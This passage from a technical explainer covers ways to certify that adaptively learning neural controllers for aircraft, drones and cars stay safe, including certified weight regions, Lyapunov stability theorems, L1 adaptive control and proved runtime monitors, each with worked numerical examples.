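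Proof times are also hard to predict. For the same property, PyRAT's slowest proof took four times as long as its fastest, although the networks had the same layout. Because the problem is NP-complete, engineers cannot assume that every proof will finish within a short time limit. The controller therefore needs a rule for proofs that finish late.

One simple rule is to keep using the last weights that passed verification while a separate copy of the network learns. The controller adopts the copy's weights only after the verifier approves them, so a slow proof delays the update. If a wing has just broken, however, the approved weights may be wrong for the damaged aircraft, and a delay of several seconds could be too long.

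## Certifying in advance which weight changes are safe

Engineers can prove the requirement in advance for a whole region of weights, such as the range from 0 to 1 for the neuron that drives a valve. Updates that stay within that region then need no new proof. *Provably Safe Model Updates*, by Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues, extends this idea to networks with several layers.

They call such a region a *locally invariant domain*, meaning a connected set of weight settings that includes the current one. For every setting in the region, the network's average score on its old task stays within a chosen limit. In their experiments the score is the error rate, so a limit of 10% means that every network in the region gets at least 90% of the old task right. Because the definition does not depend on the new data or the learning rule, the guarantee holds for any update that stays in the region, even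 if an attacker chose the data.

A region containing only the current weights is valid but allows no learning, so the researchers look for the largest region they can certify.

### A box around two weights

Consider a neuron with two inputs between 0 and 1:

y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

The requirement is y ≤ 1, and the current weights are (0.4, 0.3). As long as both weights are positive, the output is largest when both inputs are 1, where it equals w₁ + w₂. This sum is currently 0.7, which leaves a slack of 0.3.

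The exact safe region for positive weights is the triangle w₁ + w₂ ≤ 1. In a large network it is too complicated to compute, so the researchers use a box, with separate lower and upper limits for each weight. Suppose the box lets w₁ move by up to a in either direction from 0.4, and w₂ by up to b from 0.3. Both weights could rise at once, so a + b must not exceed 0.3. The area of the box is 4ab, which is largest when a and b are both 0.15. The box then allows w₁ up to 0.55 and w₂ up to 0.45.

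Suppose a later task calls for the weights (0.65, 0.3). *Projection* replaces a proposed setting with the nearest one in the region. For a box, this means clipping each weight to its limits, which gives (0.55, 0.3). Clipping is fast enough even for the F-15's 80 updates a second. But the proposed weights were safe, since their total is only 0.95. A box limits each weight separately, so it cannot let one weight rise further on the condition that the other stays where it is. A longer, narrower box could allow (0.65, 0.3), but it would rule out other safe settings, such as (0.4, 0.4).

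Engineers can recover some of this loss by certifying a new box around the clipped weights. At (0.55, 0.3) the slack is 0.15, so the new box allows w₁ to rise to 0.625. A third box, around (0.625, 0.3), raises the limit to 0.6625, which is enough for the later task.

### Bounds for every network in the box

The worst case is easy to see for two weights, but for larger networks Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues use *interval bound propagation*, which replaces every weight with its range and calculates the resulting range of values layer by layer. If a weight lies between 0.7 and 0.9 and the input is 0.5, their product lies between 0.35 and 0.45. If the next layer multiplies this by a weight between 1 and 1.2, the new product lies between 0.35 and 0.54.

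A network that classifies images gives each class a score and picks the class with the highest. The researchers certify an old example if the lowest possible score for the right class is above the highest possible score for every other class. For example, if "cat" scores between 2.1 and 2.6 and "truck" between 0.5 and 1.9, every network in the box scores "cat" above "truck". The guaranteed accuracy is the share of old examples certified this way. The calculation takes at most four times as much compute as running the network normally.

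Uncertainty in an early layer grows as it passes through later layers, so the ranges certified as safe for early weights are usually narrow. In a deep network, these weights may have almost no room to change.

### Searching for the largest box

The search has to balance the size of the box against the requirement. The researchers use *primal-dual optimisation*, which puts an adjustable price on using up the slack. For the two-weight neuron, the quantity to maximise could be

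log a + log b + λ(0.3 − a − b)

The logarithms increase as the box grows, while λ sets the penalty per unit of width. The search alternates between changing a and b to increase the total and adjusting λ, which it raises if a + b is above 0.3 and lowers if a + b is below 0.3. At a = b = 0.1 and λ = 5, widening either side adds 10 per unit to the logarithms and 5 per unit to the penalty, so the box grows. If both sides reach 0.2, their sum exceeds 0.3 by 0.1 and λ rises. The search settles at a = b = 0.15, with λ about 6.7.

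For a full network, the slack is the gap between the permitted error and the error bound computed from the intervals. Accuracy changes in jumps, so it has no useful gradient to guide the search, and the researchers use a smooth substitute. The search may end slightly outside the limit, so they then certify the final box using the real accuracy.

In one run the box kept growing for 1,000 steps, but the smaller boxes from early in the run gave better accuracy on the next task. The search seemed to enlarge the box by widening the ranges of unimportant weights, while the ranges of the important ones barely changed. The method therefore saves several boxes during the run and uses either the one nearest to the proposed weights or the one that works best on the current data.

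Knowing what the network will have to learn next also helps. In a test on handwritten digits, a network whose weights were confined to an ordinary box reached only 20% accuracy on its second pair of digits. The researchers then used examples of that pair to decide which weights should stay free, and froze 82.5% of the weights. Accuracy rose to 73%, compared with a best result of 39% without such examples. A controller that must adapt to unexpected damage would not have them.

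### Guaranteed and observed accuracy

The main experiments used both small networks and large ones, but in the large ones the box covered only the last part:

| Task | Network | Weights inside the box | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | Two convolutional layers with about 1,800 weights, plus a final layer | All | Five pairs of digits, one after another |
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | ResNet18, with about 11 million weights | Final classifier only | Five pairs of classes, one after another |
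| Hate speech | Large language models that turn text into numbers | One added layer | From one collection of comments to five others |
| Sentiment of texts | Language models of the same kind | One added layer | From English to other languages |

On the digits, every method did well if the network was told which pair to choose from. Without that information, accuracy fell as the number of pairs grew, and the certified method did about as well as methods that offer no guarantees. In telling animals from vehicles in the CIFAR-10 photographs, the certified method was more accurate in practice than the other methods, but the accuracy it guaranteed was lower than the accuracy they achieved. On hate speech, certified updates sometimes gave slightly lower accuracy on the new comments, but they often guaranteed that the network would keep much of its accuracy on the old ones.

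A network can perform far better than its guarantee. *Continual Learning with Guarantees via Weight Interval Constraints* (Wołczyk, Piczak and colleagues, 2022) introduced an earlier box method, InterContiNet. On pictures of clothing, the network reached 95.3% accuracy on its first task, and the researchers could choose how much of that accuracy to guarantee through all later training. A setting of 95% guaranteed 95% of it, or about 90.5% accuracy. A setting of 5% guaranteed less than 5% accuracy, yet observed accuracy stayed above 90%. The stricter setting left less room for learning the later tasks.

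InterContiNet starts with a large box that may be unsafe and shrinks it until the guaranteed accuracy is high enough. Every later box must lie inside the previous one. The method accepts a valid box without looking for the largest, and Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues found that its boxes tended to collapse, which left little room for new tasks. Their own method was also faster, taking 43 seconds on two pairs of digits, including 13 to find the box. InterContiNet took 70 seconds, including 52 to find the box, and ordinary training took 16 seconds.

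*HINT* (Krukowski, Bielawska and colleagues, 2024) uses a second network to generate the weights from a short list of numbers, and puts the box around that list because it is easier to handle there. When the pair of CIFAR-10 classes to choose from was given, accuracy rose from InterContiNet's 72.6% to 90.9%. But the guarantee depends on a training penalty for changes to the second network's earlier outputs. Those outputs can still change despite the penalty, so Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues do not consider the method strictly sound. *SHIELD* (2025) also generates weights with a second network, but it certifies ranges of inputs, so it protects against altered inputs and not against updates.

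### Why checking each step is not enough

Another way to protect old behaviour is to constrain each update by removing the part that would make old answers worse, as estimated from the current slope of the loss. *Why Constrained Updates Still Forget* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on two language models with about 7 billion weights each. All 8,192 updates satisfied the constraint, but one of the models, Mistral, kept only about 4% of the answers it had previously got right.

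The slope describes how the loss changes only very near the current weights. Suppose the loss on the old task is half the squared distance from (0, 0), and the weights are at (1, 0). A step to (1, 1) is at right angles to the slope, so the constraint allows it, but the loss doubles from 0.5 to 1. The slope can also be out of date unless the program recalculates it after every update. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) describes a similar problem in fine-tuning language models, where updates may start at right angles to the directions that matter for safety but do not stay that way.

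A certified box avoids this problem because its bound covers every point the weights can reach. *Functional compatibility as a determinant of persistent neural learning* (2026) combines the two ideas by bounding the slope, and how fast the slope changes, over a whole box of weights.

### A guarantee about averages

The requirement y ≤ 1 covers every input. A guarantee about accuracy covers the average over the old task's data, and engineers can estimate that average only from a sample. They therefore need a safety margin. If they certify a box on N random examples, then with probability at least 1 − β,

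true error ≤ certified error on the sample + √(ln(1/β)/(2N))

for every network in the box. With 1,000 examples and β = 5%, the margin is 3.9 percentage points, so a box with a certified accuracy of 95% on the sample has a guaranteed accuracy of 91.1% overall. With 10,000 examples the margin falls to 1.2 points. The 5% is the chance that the sample was misleading, not the chance that any single answer is wrong.

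The formula assumes that nobody used these examples to choose the box. *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (2026) likewise calls for an independent sample when certifying this way, and adds the sample's chance of failure to that of the rest of the theorem. A guarantee that covers several saved boxes also needs a larger margin. On the digits, the researchers saved a box every 20 steps of a 200-step search, so one guarantee for all ten boxes would need a margin of 5.1 points for 1,000 examples.

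A network with a guaranteed accuracy of 91% could still fail on every picture taken at night, if such pictures are rare enough. The 9% error this allows is also far higher than the one-in-a-billion failure rate that aviation certifiers often ask for.

Engineers do not need a sample if they can list every dangerous situation. *SafeAdapt* does this for Frozen Lake, a simulated grid where an agent must reach a goal without falling into a hole. It lists every square next to a hole and the moves that are safe there. If a square has two safe moves, the network must give them a total probability above 2/3. At least one safe move then has a probability above 1/3, and the unsafe moves together have less than 1/3, so the most probable move is safe. The proof assumes that the agent always takes the most probable move.

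The researchers then retrained the agent on a lake with holes in different places and tested it again on the old one. After ordinary retraining, it avoided the old holes in 10% of runs on average. It avoided them in 60% of runs when retrained with a penalty on changes to important weights, and in every run when retrained with the certified box. All three agents learned to reach the goal on the new lake. But the certificate covers only the old holes, so it would not have prevented the agent from falling into a new one.

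### When tasks conflict or the data change

After each task, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues compute a new box and keep only its overlap with the earlier ones. If there is no overlap, the algorithm stops. For example, suppose the two-weight neuron must also output at least 0.6 when the inputs are (1, 0). This requires w₁ ≥ 0.6, but the first box only allows w₁ up to 0.55. The weights (0.6, 0.3) would satisfy both requirements, so the conflict comes only from the shape of the box, and certifying a new box around (0.55, 0.3) would resolve it. If the second task instead requires an output of 1.1 when both inputs are 1, no weights can satisfy both requirements, and engineers have to give one up.

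Certifying a new box for a real network requires examples from the old tasks. Storing up to 15,000 of them greatly improved accuracy in the harder digit tests. But each new box used 200 examples per task, and the margin for 200 examples is 8.7 points.

A network can keep a proved property and still stop being useful. In *Certified Continual Learning for Neural Network Regression*, Pham and Sun (2024) store the proved range of every neuron. After retraining, they check whether the ranges still hold, run the verifier again if any do not, and adjust the neurons' constants if that fails too. They retrained 42 ACAS Xu networks that satisfied the head-on property. Ordinary retraining broke the property in five, while their method preserved it in all 42 with almost the same accuracy.

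One network was also trained on five pairs of digits in turn. The 25 properties proved after the first pair, 0 and 1, still held at the end, but the network recognised only 34% of all digits and none from 2 to 7. With a fifth of the old training data available, accuracy was 89.5%.

The guarantee can also fail without a weight update if the inputs to the old task change. Suppose a network has a guaranteed accuracy of 90%, and 20% of its inputs start to come from conditions absent from the old data. The network could get all of those wrong, so the guaranteed accuracy falls to 0.8 × 90%, or 72%. Wołczyk and colleagues acknowledge this limit for InterContiNet, whose guarantee they calculate on the training data.

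When an aircraft is damaged, the correct commands change, so restricting the weights to a range that preserves the old commands could prevent the network from learning the new ones.

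## Stability theorems for controllers whose networks adapt in flight

Control engineers can prove that a controller's learning rule and the plant together settle near the desired motion, whatever weights the rule produces along the way. The proof does not require fixing the weights or confining the controller to its old behaviour. It usually uses a Lyapunov function, the same kind of energy-like quantity as in the F-15 engineers' proof on paper.

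### A proof with one unknown number

Let x be an error that the controller should remove, such as an unwanted roll, and let u be its command. Suppose the aircraft obeys

dx/dt = θx + u

where θ is constant but unknown. If θ is 2 and the controller does nothing, the error grows more than sevenfold every second. An engineer who knew θ could choose u = −θx − kx, with k positive. That would leave dx/dt = −kx, and the error would die away. Without that knowledge, the controller uses an estimate θ̂ and keeps updating it:

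u = −θ̂x − kx

dθ̂/dt = γx²

Here θ̂ is the only weight, and γ sets the speed of learning. As long as there is an error, θ̂ rises and the controller pushes harder. The proof uses the function

V = x²/2 + (θ − θ̂)²/(2γ)

V is zero only when the error is zero and the estimate is correct. Nobody can compute V in flight because θ is unknown, but an engineer can work out how V changes.

1. With this command, dx/dt = (θ − θ̂)x − kx. The first part of V therefore changes at the rate (θ − θ̂)x² − kx².
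2. Because θ is constant, the second part changes at the rate −(θ − θ̂)x².
3. The terms with θ − θ̂ cancel, which leaves dV/dt = −kx².

Engineers choose the learning rule to produce this cancellation. Since V never rises, neither x nor θ̂ can grow without limit. V also cannot fall below zero, so the integral of kx² over all time is at most the starting value of V. If x kept returning to some fixed nonzero size, the integral would eventually exceed that bound, so x must go to zero. The argument holds for every constant θ and every starting point.

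The theorem does not show that θ̂ reaches θ. Once x is zero, the estimate stops changing, and any final value above θ − k is enough to remove the error. The theorem therefore avoids one of the difficulties Jacklin identified, that a learning controller may have no single correct set of weights to test for.

### How fast the error disappears

Jacklin objects that a Lyapunov proof guarantees only that the system will eventually be stable, and that a controller that learns too slowly may be useless. The example can be solved exactly, and the solution shows how much the proof leaves undetermined. In the table, θ = 2 and k = 1, and each run starts with x = 1 and θ̂ = 0.

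| Learning speed γ | Largest error | Time until the error is below 0.1 | Final θ̂ | Longest delay tolerated afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10.0 | 8.3 seconds | 2.0 | 0.38 seconds |
| 1 | 1.4 | 3.0 seconds | 2.4 | 0.34 seconds |
| 100 | 1.0 | 0.3 seconds | 11.0 | 0.12 seconds |

All three runs satisfy the theorem, but in the first the error grows tenfold before it shrinks, which could destroy an aircraft. The proof does give an upper limit on the error, because x²/2 can never exceed the starting value of V. For the slowest run the limit is 20, twice the largest error that occurs. But engineers need to know how large θ could be to calculate this limit.

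Fast learning can instead make the controller less tolerant of delay. The last column gives the longest lag between measurement and action that the controller could tolerate with θ̂ fixed at its final value. In the third run θ̂ ends far above θ, so the controller reacts much more strongly than it needs to, and a delay of 0.12 seconds brings it to the edge of instability. This illustrates Jacklin's objection about margins, which is that a Lyapunov proof does not measure how close the system is to instability. He adds that engineers have had to find workable learning speeds by trial and error.

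### L1 adaptive control

*L1 adaptive control* aims to combine fast learning with a guaranteed margin. Jacklin's paper cites an early version from 2006. In *Stability Margins of L1 Adaptive Controller*, Cao and Hovakimyan describe a design with three parts. A companion model predicts the aircraft's motion from the current estimates. A fast learning rule corrects the estimates when the prediction is wrong, and projection keeps them within known limits. A low-pass filter then removes rapid changes from the command, so the estimates can change quickly without shaking the control surfaces.

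The filter must respond fast enough that the largest possible size of the unknown part of the aircraft's behaviour, multiplied by a measure of how much of that part gets past the filter, is less than 1. Suppose that in the example θ could be as large as 2 and the desired motion is dx/dt = −x. The unknown part can then be as large as 3. A filter that responds at a rate of 2 per second gives 3 × 0.5 = 1.5, which is too large, but raising the rate to 10 per second reduces the product to about 0.46, which meets the condition.

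When the condition holds, the aircraft and its commands stay within a fixed distance of an ideal reference system at every moment, including the first few seconds. Making learning 100 times as fast cuts that distance to a tenth. Cao and Hovakimyan also derive a gain margin and a lower limit on the delay the system can tolerate. *Design and Analysis of a Novel L1 Adaptive Control Architecture* shows that as learning gets faster, the delay an ordinary adaptive controller can tolerate shrinks towards zero, as in the table, while the L1 controller's stays above a positive limit.

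These results answer Jacklin's objections about speed and margins only if the designers know the direction in which the control acts and limits on the unknown quantities, and if the companion model starts in the same state as the aircraft.

The filter may also remove much of the point of adapting. Ortega and Panteley (2014), in *Adaptation is Unnecessary in L1-"Adaptive" Control*, show this with a short calculation. Suppose the command follows the adaptive law through a filter of speed c:

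du/dt = −c(u + θ̂x + kx)

Since u + θx equals dx/dt, the same equation can be written as

du/dt = −c(dx/dt + kx) + c(θ − θ̂)x

The first term is a PI controller, a standard fixed controller that responds to the current error and its accumulated total. Its settings, c and ck, do not depend on θ or the estimate. Ortega and Panteley prove that the last term tends to zero if the system stays bounded, and that the L1 controller cannot keep the system bounded if the PI controller does not stabilise it.

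Ortega and Panteley's proof covers linear systems with a single command, so it does not settle the matter for an aircraft in turbulent air. Defenders of L1 control have also replied to other critics. *Voltage Control of DC Islanded Microgrids* (2018), for example, argues that one critique put the filter in the wrong place. But where Ortega and Panteley's result applies, engineers could use the PI controller and measure its margins in the ordinary way, with no learning to certify.

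### From one number to a neural network

A real aircraft's aerodynamics are more complicated than θx. Engineers replace that term with an unknown function f(x) and assume that, over a limited range of x, a neural network with some ideal set of weights would match f to within an error ε. In the simplest version, only the last layer learns. The earlier layers turn x into a fixed list of features φ(x), and the network's output is the weighted sum ŵ·φ(x).

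The command becomes u = −ŵ·φ(x) − kx, and the learning rule becomes dŵ/dt = γxφ(x). The calculation then goes through as before, except that the network's error does not cancel:

dV/dt ≤ −kx² + ε|x|

This guarantees that V falls when |x| is greater than ε/k, but not when it is smaller. With ε = 0.2 and k = 2, V must fall whenever the error is above 0.1, but below that it may rise. The theorem therefore only guarantees that x ends up near zero, not at zero. If the weights stay bounded, the long-run root-mean-square error is at most ε/k, although the error can briefly be larger. A larger k tightens this limit but makes the controller react more strongly, which again reduces the delay it can tolerate.

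The condition on the weights matters because the weights can drift while the error stays small. In the one-number example, γx² is never negative, so θ̂ can never decrease. A steady gust that holds x slightly away from zero makes θ̂ rise forever, though more and more slowly. The aircraft may seem to fly well until the controller has become too aggressive for the delays in its sensors and actuators.

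The F-15 already used the three common remedies: fixed limits on the weights (projection), a dead zone for small errors, and a pull back towards zero (leakage). In a simulated flight controller described by Emami and colleagues, a form of leakage called σ-modification prevented one network's weights from drifting, and the proof gave an inequality of the form

dV/dt < −κV + C

V then falls whenever it is above C/κ, so everything in the loop stays bounded. But leakage also pulls correct weights towards zero, so even a perfect network would leave some error.

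*Verification for Machine Learning, Autonomy, and Neural Networks Survey* (Xiang, Musau and colleagues, 2018) summarises many neural controllers whose proofs reach much the same conclusion: all signals stay bounded, and the tracking error ends in a small region around zero.

### Damage that changes the equation

Jacklin's most serious objection is that the proof needs a model of the aircraft. He writes that if damage changes the values in that model, engineers can say nothing about stability. That is true of a proof for a fixed controller but too strong for an adaptive one, because the adaptive proof depends on the form of the equation, not on the value of θ. If θ jumps from 2 to 5, V jumps too, and then starts falling again from its new value.

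But damage can also change the form of the equation. Suppose a broken linkage reverses the effect of a control surface, so that dx/dt = θx − u. The same controller now produces dx/dt = (θ + θ̂ + k)x. The error raises the estimate, which makes the error grow faster. L1 control does not help, because it assumes that engineers know which way the control acts.

The proof also assumes that the control input has no limit. If θ = 2, x = 1 and the damaged surface can only deliver commands between −1 and 1, then dx/dt is at least 1, so the error grows however well the controller has learned.

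Jacklin makes a similar criticism of barrier certificates, which are proofs meant to show that a system will not reach an unsafe region. They too need a model of the aircraft, along with a mathematical description of the unsafe region. He suggests software that checks in flight whether the conditions for successful adaptation still hold.

### Neural-Fly: a drone that learns the wind

In *Neural-Fly Enables Rapid Learning for Agile Flight in Strong Winds*, O'Connell, Shi and colleagues (2022) applied this kind of theorem to a real drone, which they tested in a wind tunnel with 1,296 fans.

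Most of the learning happened before the test flights. The researchers trained a network to predict the force of the air on the drone from its velocity, tilt and rotor commands, using 12 minutes of flight in six steady winds of up to 6.1 metres per second. They also trained a second network to identify the wind from the first network's outputs, and trained the first to make this difficult, so its outputs came to represent what the winds had in common. In flight the first network is frozen, and the controller adapts only 12 coefficients that combine its outputs, four for each direction of force. It updates them 50 times a second on a small, cheap computer.

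The update combines leakage with corrections for two errors, one in the predicted force and one in following the path. The theorem assumes that the planned path has bounded derivatives (no infinitely sharp changes), that the measurement noise is bounded, and that the drone obeys standard equations of motion and receives the force that the controller commands. Its conclusion is that the position error shrinks exponentially to within a radius of at most

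C₁ × (largest network error) + C₂ × (largest measurement noise) + C₃ × (λ × largest size of the ideal coefficients + fastest rate at which they change)

where λ is the strength of the leakage. The coefficients do not have to reach their ideal values.

Exponential convergence partly answers Jacklin's objection about speed. At a rate of 2 per second, for example, the bound on the remaining excess error falls by about 86% every second. O'Connell and colleagues also prove that the rate stays positive even if the network outputs only zeros. In that case, the rate depends on λ and on the strength of the ordinary feedback relative to the drone's mass. Stronger leakage can raise this rate, but it also adds to the final radius.

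The drone flew six laps of a figure-eight 2.5 metres wide in each wind. The table gives the mean position error in centimetres.

| Controller | No wind | 4.2 m/s | 8.5 m/s | 12.1 m/s | Varying, 6.1 to 10.9 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional nonlinear | 10.8 | 9.9 | 14.7 | 21.6 | 28.2 |
| L1 adaptive | 4.2 | 5.2 | 11.1 | 21.3 | 11.6 |
| Incremental nonlinear dynamic inversion | 6.3 | 5.9 | 8.2 | 10.1 | 10.3 |
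| Neural-Fly without the learned network | 5.0 | 5.7 | 6.9 | 11.2 | 12.1 |
| Neural-Fly with another drone's network | 3.4 | 4.4 | 5.9 | 9.4 | 8.0 |
| Neural-Fly | 2.9 | 3.7 | 5.3 | 8.7 | 6.9 |

Neural-Fly had the smallest error in every wind, including winds about twice as strong as any in its training data. Its error still tripled between still air and the strongest wind. This is consistent with the theorem, because the radius grows with the network's error, but the theorem gives no values for C₁, C₂ and C₃, so nobody could have used it to predict the 8.7 centimetres. The L1 controller did well in light wind but was barely better than the conventional one at 12.1 metres per second, which O'Connell and colleagues attribute to the lag in the L1 controller's estimate of the force.

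The flying drone also differed from the one in the theorem. A separate standard controller had to tilt the drone to produce the commanded force, and computing and communication added a delay of 15 to 30 milliseconds. The proof assumes continuous learning, but the computer updated in steps. When the researchers first tried a simple conversion to steps, a matrix that sets the learning speeds sometimes lost a property the proof relies on, so they had to design the update differently.

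### Adapting every layer

Neural-Fly can learn only combinations of the features that its frozen layers supply. If damage creates forces that these features cannot represent, ε becomes large and the guarantee becomes too loose to be useful. Adapting all the layers could reduce that error, but O'Connell and colleagues warn that this is too slow for robots' onboard computers and could produce unpredictable outputs that make the system unstable.

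Warren Dixon's group at the University of Florida has developed proofs for controllers of this kind. These proofs are difficult because weights in different layers multiply one another. For example, the network y = w₁w₀x outputs 1 when both weights and the input are 1. If the ideal weights are 1.1 and 1.2, the ideal output for that input is 1.32, and adding the separate effects of the two changes gives a close estimate, 1 + 0.1 + 0.2 = 1.3. If the ideal weights are 2 and 3, the ideal output is 6, but the same method gives 4.

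As *Adaptive Control as an Information Gradient Flow* (2026) explains, the proofs use this kind of straight-line approximation for the whole network and treat the remainder as an extra error. They therefore need a limit on how far the weights can be from their ideal values. The update rules in *Lyapunov-Based Deep Neural Networks for Adaptive Control of Stochastic Nonlinear Systems* (2024) use both projection and leakage to provide this limit.

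Researchers have since extended the approach to other types of network. *Lyapunov-Based Graph Neural Networks for Adaptive Control of Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) applies it to graph neural networks that control groups of vehicles. *Lyapunov-based Adaptive Transformer (LyAT) for Control of Stochastic Nonlinear Systems* (2025) applies it to a transformer, the type of network behind chatbots. *LyLA-Therm* (2025) adds random changes to the weights so that the controller explores more, and reduces these changes as learning progresses. Because of this randomness, its guarantee holds only with a certain probability.

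Most of these theorems concern tracking and do not show that the network has learned the aircraft's true behaviour. The classical condition for such learning is *persistent excitation*, which requires the flight to keep producing varied data indefinitely. Engineers cannot verify in flight that a nonlinear system meets this condition. Hart, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *System Identification and Control Using Lyapunov-Based Deep Neural Networks without Persistent Excitation*, replace it with a weaker one. Their controller stores past measurements and keeps learning from them, so the flight needs to be varied only long enough to fill the memory. *Concurrent Learning-Based Inertial Parameter Estimation and Control of Quadrotors* (2026) similarly uses stored data to estimate physical properties of a drone.

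Hart and colleagues also have to decide which weights count as correct, because different weights can give the same output. In the network w₁w₀x, for example, the pairs (2, 3) and (1, 6) are equivalent. A penalty on large weights favours the smallest pair with the same product, about (2.45, 2.45), but (−2.45, −2.45) is just as small. They therefore search only a bounded region and accept a solution that is the best in its neighbourhood. Under their conditions, the weights of every layer converge to near that solution. In simulations, their method modelled the unknown behaviour 40.5% to 73.6% more accurately than the baseline, but the tracking error stayed about the same. As with θ̂ in the one-number example, good tracking did not depend on learning the right values.

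Patil (2026), in *Neural ODEs Meet Concurrent Learning*, compares whole predicted trajectories with measured ones and gives formulas for both the convergence rate and the final error in the weights. These formulas answer Jacklin's question about speed more fully than a stability proof alone. But Patil notes that without informative data, no learning rule can locate the weights more precisely than projection already does. The theorem also assumes that another controller keeps the system's motion bounded, so it covers how accurately the network learns but does not prove that an aircraft would remain stable. Patil tested the method only in simulation, where it had the lowest median prediction error on three of four systems when velocity measurements were noisy.

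### Proofs and certification officials

The newer theorems do not resolve Jacklin's objection that certification officials may not trust a proof only specialists can follow. If anything, they strengthen it, because a proof for a deep network needs many more conditions than the three steps for θ.

Jacklin thought that Lyapunov analysis might never provide the assurance needed for certification and expected realistic simulation to play a larger part. He proposed testing learning algorithms on artificial aircraft models that have a single known answer, to show that the algorithms work at least under ideal conditions.

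Jacklin also describes a way to obtain stability margins, which officials already understand. For the X-38, an experimental crew return vehicle, NASA engineers developed a method that adds small elevator and rudder movements at chosen frequencies and calculates the margins in flight from the vehicle's response. The results agreed well with a detailed simulation. Jacklin suggests extending the method to adaptive controllers, although each measurement would apply only to the network's weights at that moment.

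### Obstacles and other limits

A stability theorem is about how closely an aircraft follows its planned path. It does not show that the path is safe, so a stable controller will still steer the aircraft into an obstacle if the path leads there.

Some proofs do include limits on the motion. Several controllers in Xiang and colleagues' survey use a *barrier Lyapunov function*, which grows without bound as the system approaches a limit. In the one-number example, suppose that |x| must stay below b. An engineer can replace x²/2 in V with

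½ ln(b²/(b² − x²))

and change the learning rule to dθ̂/dt = γx²/(b² − x²). The terms with θ − θ̂ cancel again, so V never rises, and x can never reach b. With b = 1.2, an error that starts at 1 stays below 1.2, whereas it reached 10 in the slowest run of the original controller. The proof still assumes unlimited commands, so it would fail for a control surface that had reached its stop.

Avoiding obstacles also requires a link between the controller and the program that plans the path. *Safe Feedback Motion Planning* (2020) uses L1 control to calculate a tube around the planned path within which the vehicle will stay. The planner can then choose a path whose whole tube is clear of obstacles. The tube's radius depends on how far the vehicle starts from the path and on allowances that the designer chooses, which the filter and the learning rule must be fast enough to meet.

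In Neural-Fly's most demanding flights, a drone 85 centimetres wide flew through gates 110 centimetres wide in a wind of 3.1 metres per second, with a minimum clearance of about 10 centimetres. To prove beforehand that the drone would not hit a gate, the researchers would have needed a guaranteed radius smaller than that clearance, including during the first seconds after a gust.

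## A proved monitor around an unproved learner

A stability theorem depends on the learning rule, so engineers who change the rule need a new proof. They can avoid this by leaving the learner unproved and proving the safety of a small, fixed component that can overrule it.

The basic design, called the *Simplex architecture*, combines an unverified high-performance controller, a simpler controller that engineers trust, and a rule for switching between them. The rule has to switch to the trusted controller while that controller can still recover. The F-15 had much the same parts, but its engineers set the monitor's limits by simulation, and the monitor alone was too slow for the worst failures.

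Xiang and colleagues count such designs among the most promising for autonomous machines, because they consider it unrealistic to verify every component.

### The braking proof

*How to Model and Prove Hybrid Systems with KeYmaera* (Quesel, Mitsch and colleagues, 2015) derives an exact switching rule for a car that must stop before a stop sign. The car has speed v, brakes at a rate B and accelerates at a rate A. Its controller makes a new decision at least every T seconds. Braking is the trusted fallback, so the car may accelerate only if it could still stop before the sign after T seconds of acceleration.

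1. A car with speed v needs a distance of v²/(2B) to stop.
2. If it first accelerates for T seconds, it covers vT + AT²/2 and reaches a speed of v + AT.
3. Stopping from that speed takes (v + AT)²/(2B), which equals v²/(2B) + (A/B)(AT²/2 + vT).
4. Adding the distances in steps 2 and 3 gives the condition for accelerating:

distance ahead ≥ v²/(2B) + (A/B + 1)(AT²/2 + vT)

With v = 10 m/s, B = 5 m/s², A = 2 m/s² and T = 0.1 seconds, the car needs about 11.4 metres. Of this, 10 metres is the ordinary stopping distance, 1 metre is the distance it covers while accelerating, and 0.4 metres is the extra distance it needs to brake from the higher speed.

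The proof uses the invariant that the distance ahead is always at least the stopping distance, v²/(2B). The condition ensures that acceleration preserves it. Braking preserves it too, because the distance ahead and the stopping distance shrink by the same amount. As long as the invariant holds, the distance ahead cannot fall below zero.

Suppose the car is 12 metres from the sign and accelerates. After 0.1 seconds it is 10.99 metres away and travelling at 10.2 m/s. It would need 11.8 metres to accelerate again, so it has to brake. It can stop in 10.4 metres.

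A fixed safety margin would not be enough, because the condition adds 1.4 metres to the stopping distance at 10 m/s and 4.2 metres at 30 m/s.

Quesel and colleagues used KeYmaera, a theorem prover for *hybrid systems*, which combine a computer's discrete decisions with continuous motion. Its successor, KeYmaera X, relies on a much smaller core of code being correct for its proofs to be trustworthy. In *KeYmaera X Tutorial*, Fulton, Mitsch and Platzer (2016) put the core at 1,652 lines, compared with 65,989 for KeYmaera, though these are developers' own estimates.

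A prover can also help engineers find the right condition. When Quesel and colleagues tried to prove that a version of the car with no limit on acceleration was safe, the proof failed, and one of the unproved formulas was the stopping-distance rule in another form. But a proof can succeed for the wrong reason. They describe a cruise control that must not exceed a set speed, with equations of motion that apply only up to that speed. Even a controller that always accelerates is provably safe here, because the model leaves out speeds above the limit.

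### Why learning does not affect the proof

The braking proof does not depend on how the controller chooses among the permitted actions. In a later version of the example, the controller may choose any acceleration from −B to A whenever the condition holds. Researchers call such a set of permitted actions a *control envelope*. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) points out that a proof about an envelope covers infinitely many controllers, although engineers still have to show that a particular controller stays inside it.

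One could try to prove that a frozen network never chooses a forbidden action. An adaptive network would need a new proof after each update, so it is simpler to check each action before the car carries it out. The weights do not appear in the theorem, so learning can change them in any way without affecting it. The invariant concerns the car's speed and distance, whereas the valve neuron's concerned the weight itself.

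Fulton and Platzer (2018) applied this idea to reinforcement learning in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*. Their method, Justified Speculative Control, repeats four steps:

1. A *model monitor* checks whether the car's last movement fits the equations of motion.
2. If it does, a *controller monitor* removes every action that the proof does not permit, and the learner chooses from the rest.
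3. If it does not, the learner may choose any action.
4. The learner updates its estimates from the result.

For example, a car that accelerates from 10 m/s at 2 m/s² should travel 1.01 metres in 0.1 seconds. If it travels 1.3 metres, the movement does not fit the model. Real cars never match their equations perfectly, so in *Safe AI for CPS*, Fulton and Platzer add a bounded disturbance to the acceleration and enlarge the braking distance to allow for it.

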